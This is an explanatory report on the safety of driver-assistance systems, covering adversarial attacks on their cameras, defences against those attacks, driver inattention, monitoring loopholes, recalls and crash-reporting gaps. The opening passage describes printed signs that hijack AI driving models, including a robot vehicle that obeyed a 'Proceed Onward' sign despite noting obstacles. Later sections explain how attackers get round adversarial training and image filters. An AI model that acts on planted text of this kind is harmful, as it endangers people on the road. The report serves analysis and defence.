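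Some driving systems now use models that also read text, so written commands could be used to attack them. The Drive's *research shows how self driving ai can be hijacked* (2026) describes printed signs that worked in 81.8% of simulated driving tests. In the physical test, a small robot vehicle in a hallway followed a sign reading "Proceed Onward" even though its output noted that it might hit obstacles.

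This research adds new kinds of attack but little evidence about factory-installed systems. The strongest demonstrations on products people can buy are still the older Tesla tests and the shadow attack, in which a car with a comma 3X hit a barrier.

### Malicious use on public roads

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using such an attack on a public road. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild", and the crash investigations described so far found none.

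One explanation is that the threat is mostly theoretical. Most attacks in the sign study failed, and an attacker could much more easily take down a stop sign or drop something heavy onto a highway, which endangers every driver and requires no knowledge of neural networks. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, who compared the lane stickers to a booby trap and thought it would be extremely hard to set a limit for such interference.

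The other explanation is that attacks happen but nobody recognizes them afterwards. A dirty patch looks like a bad road repair. A phantom image disappears, and creating one takes only a few hundred dollars of equipment and no special expertise, according to Nassi and colleagues. A hacked billboard could also reach many cars. *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, from Americans for Ben-Gurion University, lists extortion, terrorism and mischief among the possible motives.

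An attack that affects many cars is unlikely to go unnoticed. A patch that steered every passing openpilot car to the left would cause a cluster of crashes or complaints at one spot, and the patch would still be there when someone came to look. A single flash aimed at one car is much easier to miss. After the Philadelphia crash, investigators had two seconds of sensor readings and one tiny image, which might not have shown a sign that had appeared beside the road a moment earlier.

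If investigators recognize only one attack in ten, they have a 59% chance of missing all of five attacks (0.9⁵), but only a 0.5% chance of missing all of 50 (0.9⁵⁰). The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a handful. For hidden signs on factory systems, the view that the threat is theoretical fits the tests better. That view is less convincing for fake signs, which need to work only once, and for openpilot, whose code anyone can study.

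### Training on attacks and filtering the image

Many defences also help against accidental errors, such as those caused by fences and restaurant signs. Stopping an attacker is harder, because someone who knows the defence can design an attack around it.

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. The goal is to find network weights θ that do well even on the worst allowed change δ to each image x:

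minimize over θ: average of [max over δ of error(θ, x + δ)]

The computer searches for a harmful change to an image, trains the network to give the correct answer for the changed image, and repeats this for the next image. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computing. The network becomes robust only to the kinds of changes the developers included.

An attacker who has the hardened model can run the search again. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, this got past adversarial training. Sato and Chen note that robustness and performance typically trade off, so the defence can also make normal driving worse. A lane detector that learns to ignore suspicious marks may also ignore temporary lines in a work zone.

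Filtering is meant to remove the attack from the image before the network receives it. Blurring weakens fine patterns, but it also weakens distant lane lines. Averaging over three pixels reduces the contrast of a one-pixel-wide line from 30% to 10%. An attacker who knows the filter can include it when searching for patterns and keep only those that still work after filtering. The shadow attack gets past shadow-reducing software in a similar way.

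Filters did not stop the scratched-lens attack either. Software that removes lens flare reduced the distance error but risked removing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes increased the error. The researchers conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the lens itself.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, also prefers to fix the cause rather than add more training examples. Her team changed conventional stereo software to recognize repeating patterns and prevent wrong matches, and modified the AI models separately. The University of Florida announcement gives no error rates, so it is unclear how well these changes work or how they affect normal driving.

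### Checking whether an object makes sense

Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, a defense against phantoms. Four small neural networks each check one aspect of a detected sign: whether its surroundings are a plausible place for a sign, its surface, its brightness, and how its image shifts as the car moves, which indicates depth. A fifth network combines their results. In the test, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real signs.

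The test set had 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had been real signs, zero errors would still be compatible with an error rate of about one in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 100 real signs a day would ignore one about every 17 days. The researchers also collected their images at night and projected the phantoms onto only nine surfaces, so performance in daylight or on a billboard could differ.

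An attacker who knows about GhostBusters has to fool several networks at once. The researchers tried eight attacks with full access to the system, a more serious test than most defences get, and found the combination much more resistant than any single network. Nassi concedes that it isn't perfect, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

A simpler defence is to require an object to appear for longer before the system reacts. A system that waited a full second before accepting a stop sign would have ignored the half-second phantom. The attacker can respond by showing the sign for longer, though this makes it easier for people to notice. Waiting also slows the system's response to real objects.

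### A second sensor that the attacker has not fooled

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* measures how much independent data can help. Chen and colleagues ran openpilot 0.9.7 in a simulator, where it approached slower traffic at 50 mph. They inserted the kind of false data a patch could cause, which made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 meters farther away, bent the steering path, or did both. Without protection, all the attacked runs ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented.

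| Protection | False distance | False steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a 2.5-second reaction time | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking using an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Independent data made emergency braking completely effective against false distances but barely improved it against false steering, where braking helped only when there was a vehicle ahead. Surprisingly, adding emergency braking to the driver's own intervention reduced the share of accidents prevented in the last column from 69% to 52%. The simulation gave emergency braking priority over the driver, so it could override the steering correction that would have kept the car in its lane. Faster drivers did better against false steering, preventing 78% of accidents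 with a one-second reaction time.

The 100% figure is a best case because the simulated sensor was always given the distance to the car ahead. Ford's real radar and camera failed to trigger emergency braking for the stopped car in Philadelphia. The simulated openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, mostly when the car ahead braked to a stop.

An attacker's task depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. If either sensor can trigger braking, the attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle, but only one to fake an obstacle. If both must agree, it is the other way around.

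Someone who knows that a car has radar can also attack the lane lines, since radar does not detect paint. A detailed map can provide a check on the lanes, but only if it is current and the car knows its position to within a fraction of a lane. Timing can help an attacker too. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) reports an attack on cruise control that caused hazards 142.9 times as often as simpler attacks, in tests that included driver intervention and emergency braking. A ratio this large may partly mean that the simpler attacks almost never worked.

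### Steering by how certain the lane estimate is

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues assume that a patch will sometimes fool the lane detector and try to limit how much the error affects the steering. They modified the version of openpilot that still used lane lines. That version averaged the left line, the right line and a separately predicted path, giving each a weight based on its confidence score.

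This averaging made the dirty road patch more effective. As the car approached the patch, confidence in both lane lines dropped, so more weight went to the predicted path, which the patch had also bent.

In the new method, a drop in confidence below a threshold switches the software to a different calculation. A second network estimates the uncertainty σ of 192 points along the lane lines:

σ² = σ_data² + σ_model²

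The network directly outputs σ_data, an estimate of the noise in the image. To get σ_model, the software runs the network 20 times, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in certain layers each time, and measures how much the results vary. Large variation suggests the image is unlike the training data.

The software then moves each line toward the middle of the lane by its uncertainty. It gives the more certain line more weight and blends the result with openpilot's original path:

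path = (1 − c) × (w_left × left + w_right × right) + c × original path

Here c is the overall confidence, and each line's weight w is the other line's share of the total uncertainty. Suppose a straight lane has lines 1.8 meters on either side of its center, and a patch shifts both detected lines and the original path 0.8 meters to the left. With left as positive, the detected lines are at 2.6 and −1.0 meters. If their uncertainties are 1.2 and 0.4 meters, the adjusted lines are at 1.4 and −0.6 meters, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Their weighted average is −0.1 meters. If c = 0.3, the final path is 0.17 meters left of center instead of 0.8.

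The correction in this example depends on the left line being less certain than the right. If both lines were equally uncertain, the adjustments would cancel out and the path would stay 0.8 meters off. The method therefore also keeps the detector's results from the last seven frames, about 0.35 seconds, and uses those with the highest confidence. If the car is going too fast, the method brakes at the maximum rate.

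Jiao and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s and varied the patch's position and how much of its surface carried the pattern. With the original openpilot, the car moved 0.8 to 1.2 meters sideways, enough to reach the edge of its lane. The new method reduced this to 0.1 to 0.4 meters, a reduction of 55% to 91%. On recorded images of a straight highway, the method reduced a deviation of more than 1.5 meters by about 67%.

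These are large improvements, but the researchers did not test a patch designed to defeat the method. An attacker could search for a pattern that bends the path while keeping the confidence score high, so that the protection never switches on. Such a patch might have to be more visible or have a weaker effect. An attacker could also turn the defense against the car with a pattern that only lowers confidence, which would make the car brake hard in traffic.

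Worn paint and work zones can also lower confidence, so the method could cause needless braking in normal driving. At 20 frames a second, a false trigger in one frame out of a million would brake the car about once every 14 hours. Gentler braking would make these errors less dangerous but would do little against the patch. The dirty road patch needed 0.9 seconds to push a car to the edge of its lane, and braking at 3 m/s² for that long slows the car only from 20 to 17.3 m/s, so keeping the car in its lane depends almost entirely on the corrected path.

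## Why the supervising driver often fails to catch the error

Partial driving automation depends on the driver to correct whatever the cameras and software get wrong. Ford relies on the driver when its cruise control is operating above 65 mph and does not respond to a stopped car, and Tesla pointed to the driver's role in its response to the lane stickers. But in every Level 2 crash that the NTSB has investigated, the probable cause included a driver who was inattentive or distracted because they relied too much on the automation.

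### Fewer failures, less attention

People are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. The NTSB cites decades of research in several industries on how people's attention declines when they monitor automation. Drivers may also come to trust a car that has handled the same quiet, straight stretch of highway a hundred times, and stop watching.

This means that better software does not reduce danger as much as its error rate suggests:

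uncorrected errors = system errors × share the driver misses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 1% of them. That leaves 10 uncorrected errors per million miles. An improved version makes one error every 10,000 miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year sees about one error a year instead of one a month. If this driver misses 10% of the errors, there are still 10 uncorrected errors per million miles. If the driver misses only 5%, there are 5, half as many as before the improvement.

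Nobody has measured these shares on the road, but some evidence suggests that drivers pay less attention as systems improve. According to research the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably more non-driving activities at the wheel with a carmaker's later systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier ones.

### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from Level 3 research, in which the car asks the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the interval between this request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They reviewed 100 articles, including an analysis of 520 cases with mean times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaging 2.72 seconds. For 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, they calculated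 an average of 1.14 seconds.

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning that a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. These drivers matter most for safety, but averages hide them. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

A Level 2 driver may get no request to take over, because software that misses a stopped car cannot warn about it. In fog, the warning may come too late. The driver has to notice that the car is not slowing down, which is hard because everything looks normal until braking should have started.

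At 70 mph, gentle braking should start 163 meters before a stopped car. If the driver waits one second to see whether the car will brake, 132 meters remain. A driver who then reacts in 1.14 seconds and brakes hard will stop about 34 meters short of the stopped car. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to react has 47 meters left when braking begins and, even braking hard, will hit the stopped car at about 35 mph.

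*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday traffic, recorded with openpilot-based software. Factory systems were in control in about two-thirds of the clips. Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and traffic lights, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off.

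The risk of a collision could keep rising after the driver took over. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. If a car is closing on another at 20 mph, the gap can shrink by up to 11 meters in that time.

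This does not mean the drivers made things worse, since brakes take time to slow a car and the gap was already shrinking. Wang and Zhou also found that takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in faster, relative to the remaining distance, than their model of human braking predicted. Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later than they would. But the dataset contains only takeovers, so it leaves out the most dangerous cases, in which the driver never reacts.

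### Attention over weeks of use

Many naturalistic studies, which record people during their ordinary driving, have found more distraction when the automation is on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, analyzed four such datasets. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when a Level 2 system was active than when it was available but off. Part of this difference may come from when people choose to use the system. If they switch it on mostly on easy roads, they might have picked up their phones there anyway.

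Studies that follow the same drivers over time show how their habits change. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, ran two such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described them in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the car's Level 2 system on than without it.

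The three groups of volunteers drove with different versions of the software. With the system on, the first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, whose cars had improved attention reminders, showed no such increase, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. This is weak evidence about the reminders, because each group had only nine or ten members and the researchers recruited the third from people who drove a lot on highways. An earlier trial found a larger change. Work Truck reported that over a month with the Volvo system, the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled.

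Not all studies find that automation makes drivers less attentive. Some studies of everyday driving have found little change in how often drivers do other things when the automation is on. In on-road tests for the AAA Foundation, a US traffic safety research group, drivers' workload was higher with Level 2 automation than without it, which suggests they may have been paying more attention to the road. People who know a researcher is testing them may supervise more carefully than usual, so the studies of everyday driving, though their results are mixed, are probably a better guide to daily use.

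### The two BlueCruise drivers

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds straight gets an alert. If the driver does not look back, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. But looking at the road for 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat indefinitely without an alert, spending 96% of the time not watching the road.

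The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. According to the NTSB, he spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the center screen and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. (Another passage in the same report puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds.) The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

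The driver had received two alerts to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. At the second alert, the stopped Honda was about 270 meters ahead, and gentle braking would have stopped his car in about 190 meters. A car ahead may still have hidden the Honda then. Even so, he looked back at the road only briefly after the alert.

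Euro NCAP, the European program that rates new cars for safety, has a rule for this pattern. A system must detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver exceeded this limit. Another alert might have helped, but he had already gone back to looking at the screen after two earlier ones.

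In the Philadelphia crash, the driver got one alert, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, the system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road. A cabin camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward, with a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tested whether the system would detect a driver looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. They put another person in a Mach-E of the same type, matched the seat, steering wheel and arm positions to the image, and asked the person to look at the phone, first upright and then sideways. Each time, the system classified the gaze as directed at the front windshield. When the person looked at a spot just below the windshield, the system correctly classified the gaze as off the road.

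The driver-monitoring camera points up at the driver's face, so it cannot detect an object between the steering wheel and the windshield. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but a phone held there is in the same direction as the road behind it, so the camera cannot distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

The test shows that the driver could have used her phone without an alert, but not that she did. Alcohol, possibly combined with cannabis, had also impaired her, and BlueCruise's camera system is not designed to detect impairment. The NTSB included her impairment and probable phone use in the cause of the crash. It recommended that Ford's new cars count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road.

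### Torque sensors and cabin cameras

Older systems infer the driver's attention from a torque sensor, which measures how hard something is turning the steering wheel. The sensor doesn't directly detect where the driver's hands or eyes are. In Williston, it registered the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

Ordinary behavior can mislead both kinds of monitoring:

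| | Steering-wheel torque sensor | Cabin camera |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | turning force on the wheel | direction of the head and eyes |
| Can miss | a driver who nudges the wheel while reading a message | repeated short glances at a screen, or a phone held in front of the road |
| Can object to | a hand resting still on the wheel | a long look at traffic through a side window |

In the second IIHS study, people quickly learned to satisfy a torque sensor. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. In just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half the time, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently was not turning it enough.

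From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing drivers' behavior but do not necessarily make them more attentive.

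A camera that watches the driver is a clear improvement over a steering torque sensor because it measures something closer to attention. However, research cited by the NTSB found that drivers can look straight at a hazard and still not react because they expect the car to brake. Neither sensor can detect this expectation. Using both would prevent some simple tricks, but BlueCruise monitors steering torque only in its hands-on mode because its other mode is meant to let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

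### How the safeguards rate

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of how well partial automation keeps drivers involved. It rated one of the 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The tests cover how the system monitors the driver, how soon it alerts them, what it does if they ignore the alerts, and whether it works with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off.

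When a driver stops paying attention, IIHS wants the system to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. The system should add a third kind or start slowing the car within 20 seconds, and if it hasn't started slowing the car by then, it should do so within 35. Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and started slowing the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds.

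Ford's systems met all the alert requirements and came very close to meeting all the monitoring requirements, yet the Mach-E still got a poor rating. This is probably in part because drivers can turn off emergency braking and keep using the automation.

The IIHS test driver deliberately kept looking away, so a good score for alerts would not have revealed the problem in San Antonio, where the driver kept glancing up. An alert after five seconds is well within the IIHS limit, but the limit makes little difference if a 0.2-second glance restarts the countdown.

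IIHS also tests how the car responds when the driver steers a little. GM's Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off lane centering after any manual steering, which can discourage drivers from steering. Cooperative steering instead lets the driver adjust the car's position within the lane while the system stays on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with this design were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous, though what they do on the road may differ. BlueCruise also allows cooperative steering, but neither driver was using the feature just before the crashes.

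There is much less evidence that better safeguards prevent crashes. IIHS found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles gave no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Its president, David Harkey, called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* reports that the cars were five to 11 years old, so newer systems may do better. The result is consistent with inattention cancelling out the benefits of steadier steering and following distances, but also with the systems having little effect either way.

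### The 2023 Autopilot recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered every US model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few safety changes reach so many drivers so quickly, which should make the recall a good test of whether stricter monitoring works.

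NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers unsure whether Autopilot is still steering | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk and to cancel steering and cruise control together |
| Use of Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers who disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
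| Drivers who disengage later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Alerts that are easy to overlook | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The first change deals with a confusing feature of the old design. A driver who accidentally turned the wheel too far could switch off automatic steering but leave cruise control on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. With the new option, the car also slows noticeably, so the driver can tell that Autopilot is off. But in cars that received the recall as an update, owners had to turn the option on in a menu, and they could turn it off just as easily, even while driving.

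On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened investigation RQ24009 into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had already found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a low-traction road, and five followed an accidental steering override of the kind the new option was supposed to address.

NHTSA also tested the warnings with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when they began before and after the update. This is a serious weakness for cars that have no cabin camera or whose camera can't see the driver. The test didn't measure how well the new monitoring works when the camera has a clear view.

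The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of these types. Determining whether it reduced them would require comparing crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, and for the number of warnings drivers received. These figures would still need careful interpretation, because Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes. Fewer crashes could be due to improvements in the software's driving rather than more attentive drivers.

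NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the investigation as open. There seems to be no public closing notice, so it was probably still open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The recall is the largest attempt to make drivers more attentive through software, but the public doesn't yet know whether it worked.

### What drivers are told

Carmakers say they tell drivers clearly what to do. Ford's manual reads, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." According to CBT News, a news outlet for car dealers, Tesla has said that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous and is for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over.

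Critics say the names and advertising of some driver assistance systems make them seem more capable than they are. IIHS argued that the name Autopilot "implies Tesla's system is more capable than it really is" and that advertisements for Super Cruise focus on hands-free driving. When NHTSA opened its recall investigation, CBT News reported that the agency was also concerned that the name Autopilot could mislead owners.

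Many owners overestimate what their system can do. In an IIHS survey of owners of systems from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, according to the NTSB. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things other than driving. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and locked them out, which both systems do when drivers fail to pay attention.

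The survey can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of the product. A system that steers smoothly for an hour without needing hands on the wheel may give its owner the same impression whatever it is called. Clearer names and advertising would be cheap and would probably help new owners and renters, but would not solve the whole problem. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either BlueCruise crash or in any of the Level 2 crashes it had investigated earlier. The Mountain View driver knew Autopilot had steered toward the barrier before, but he was playing a game on his phone when it happened again.

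## Why crash data, tests and rules lag behind the systems

The lack of public crash counts and mileage makes it hard to measure most of the failures described so far, not just those involved in the 2023 Autopilot recall. To work out how often a system misses a stopped car, NHTSA would need a complete list of crashes, a record of what the software was doing before each one, and the number of miles driven with it on. Its crash list is incomplete, the software records are patchy, and carmakers do not routinely report the mileage.

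### Crashes the carmaker never hears about

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, a crash meets the criteria if it involved a death, a trip to the hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment, or a tow-away.

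A carmaker can only report the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. The car in Philadelphia had automatically called 911, but the data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford's cars can send data to the company wirelessly (telematics), but Ford did not design its data programs to detect crashes, and they leave out whether an airbag deployed. Ford filed 35 reports under the order between July 2021 and December 2025, and NHTSA's database lists how the company learned of the crash for 24 of them. In 16, Ford heard from drivers or their representatives. Two list telematics as the source, but one involved a Ford test of an experimental system, and in the other, the driver reported the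 crash, according to its description.

Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and most of the others filed fewer than about 20. Yet Level 2 systems are common in other carmakers' cars too. In a study of 2023 models that did not include Tesla, 54% of the cars had lane centering.

The number of reports per car is not a reliable measure of how often each company's systems fail. Tesla has filed about one report for every 1,300 of the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's visibility investigation. Ford has filed one for every 73,000 of its 2.54 million cars with Level 2 systems, so Tesla's rate is about 55 times as high. Much of this gap must come from differences in reporting, since 83% of Tesla's reports list telematics as the source. Without those, Tesla would have about 415 reports, and its rate per car would still be roughly nine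 times Ford's. Tesla owners may use their systems more, or on more difficult roads, or the systems may fail more often. The order does not require companies to report mileage, which would help separate these explanations.

Even Tesla's count may be too low. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly. If a crash record does not correctly show which system was on, a search for FSD crashes will miss it. NHTSA believes these limitations could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it is investigating.

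### What the reports leave out

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report both crashes and the miles people drive with automation on. The NTSB has rated NHTSA's response unacceptable since 2020.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. Tesla withheld the crash description and software version in its reports on the two cars that stopped in freeway lanes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with redacted records in three more cases. Without the software version, outsiders cannot check whether a certain kind of crash became rarer after an update.

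Some of the missing information may never have been recorded. US rules for event data recorders, the "black boxes" in cars, do not require them to record whether a Level 2 system was on. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash and raised the rate from two to ten readings per second, but it did not add automation data. It had planned to consider adding such data but dropped the plan in 2025. In the European Union, according to the NTSB, recorders in all new passenger cars must save the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Such a record would have been useful in San Antonio, where the BlueCruise module saved no data.

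NHTSA amended the reporting order in June 2025 and, among other changes, stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they have no crashes, according to a 2026 agency notice. That change loses little information, but Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticizes the new version for dropping some previously required reports and doing little about under-reporting. Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* reports that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to make it permanent. The agency has since proposed continuing the data collection for three more years, which Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports.

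### How many miles it takes

Even complete data would leave a statistical problem, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose people drive N miles with a system on and nobody dies. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of this is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most about 3/N, the same rule as for the lane-keeping tests.

On US roads, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show that a system is no worse than that, N has to be:

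3/1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

One death during those miles raises the requirement to about 435 million. If the true death rate with the system on is 20% below average, drivers would need to cover around 5 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below average at all, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

Large fleets can cover these distances, but small ones struggle. If the roughly 30,000 comma.ai devices each cover 5,000 miles a year with openpilot on, they need almost two years to reach 275 million miles. By then the company will have released new versions, and the old miles may no longer count. They still count after an update that only changes the display. But a new driving network can fix one error and introduce another, so the count should probably start again, at least for the situations the new network handles differently. Tesla's Version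 15 is this kind of change.

The number of deaths over these miles also depends on both the driver and the system. A system that makes ten dangerous errors, all of which the driver catches, has the same death count as one that makes none. To measure the software alone, NHTSA would need to know how often drivers step in and what would have happened if they had not.

### Claims of fewer crashes per mile

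Tesla's best-known safety claim is that FSD (Supervised) travels more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. newmobility.news' *Reuters: Tesla used misleading safety data to win FSD approval in Europe* (2026) reports that the company presented this figure to European regulators, along with a claim that the system could save 32,000 lives a year. Reuters had asked eleven independent traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called it misleading marketing rather than a safety analysis. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's leaders have also claimed the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers.

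One flaw is that the comparison uses two definitions of a crash. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but used a federal figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. If half of them set one off, Tesla's cars would appear to crash half as often as equally safe cars. The office also noted that the federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a fairer comparison.

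Road type can have a similar effect. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four in cities, whether or not they use the system. If 90% of the miles driven with the system on are on highways, the average is 1.3 crashes per million miles. If other drivers do 40% of their miles on highways, their average is 2.8. Cars using the system would then seem to go more than twice as far between crashes, even though the system doesn't change the crash rate on either type of road.

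The average Tesla is much newer than the average American car, and newer cars usually have more safety features, as Just Auto notes in its account of the Reuters findings. Automatic emergency braking, for example, would prevent some crashes in a new Tesla even if its owner never used FSD. A fair comparison would also match drivers by age, because very young drivers crash more often and relatively few of them drive new cars.

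According to Just Auto, the claim of 32,000 lives assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times as safe as the vehicle it replaces. Anders Eriksson of the Swedish Transport Agency would not comment on Tesla's data but said that Swedish regulators "look beyond headline figures".

Tesla later improved its reporting by publishing European figures that separate highways from other roads. They cover more than 62 million miles of driving data from five countries between April and August 2026, according to Euronext's *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Cars using FSD had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, while manually driven vehicles had 137 and 490. These counts cannot be compared without the distance each group drove on each type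 of road. The small counts are also imprecise: with three collisions, the true expected number could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. The data are almost no use for estimating death rates, because at the US average rate, 62 million miles would pass without a death about half the time.

The IIHS study that found no added safety benefit in BMW and Nissan vehicles avoids the worst problems of the seven-times claim. It compared cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and accounted for differences such as headlight quality. But it did not separate crashes that happened with the system on from those that happened with it off. If owners use the system for 10% of their miles and it halves the crash rate on those miles, total crashes fall by only 5%, which is easy to miss.

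The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road safety group, argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from such systems beyond the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires. This describes the IIHS result fairly, but finding no evidence of a benefit is weaker than finding evidence that there is none.

### Tests at 25 mph, crashes at 72

Track tests avoid the mileage problem, since engineers can put a stopped car in front of a system as often as they like. But for years, they ran these tests at low speeds. The table compares the two Mach-E crashes with the tests in use when Ford built the cars. The values in the last two columns are calculated, assuming hard braking at 0.8 g and the camera from the earlier examples.

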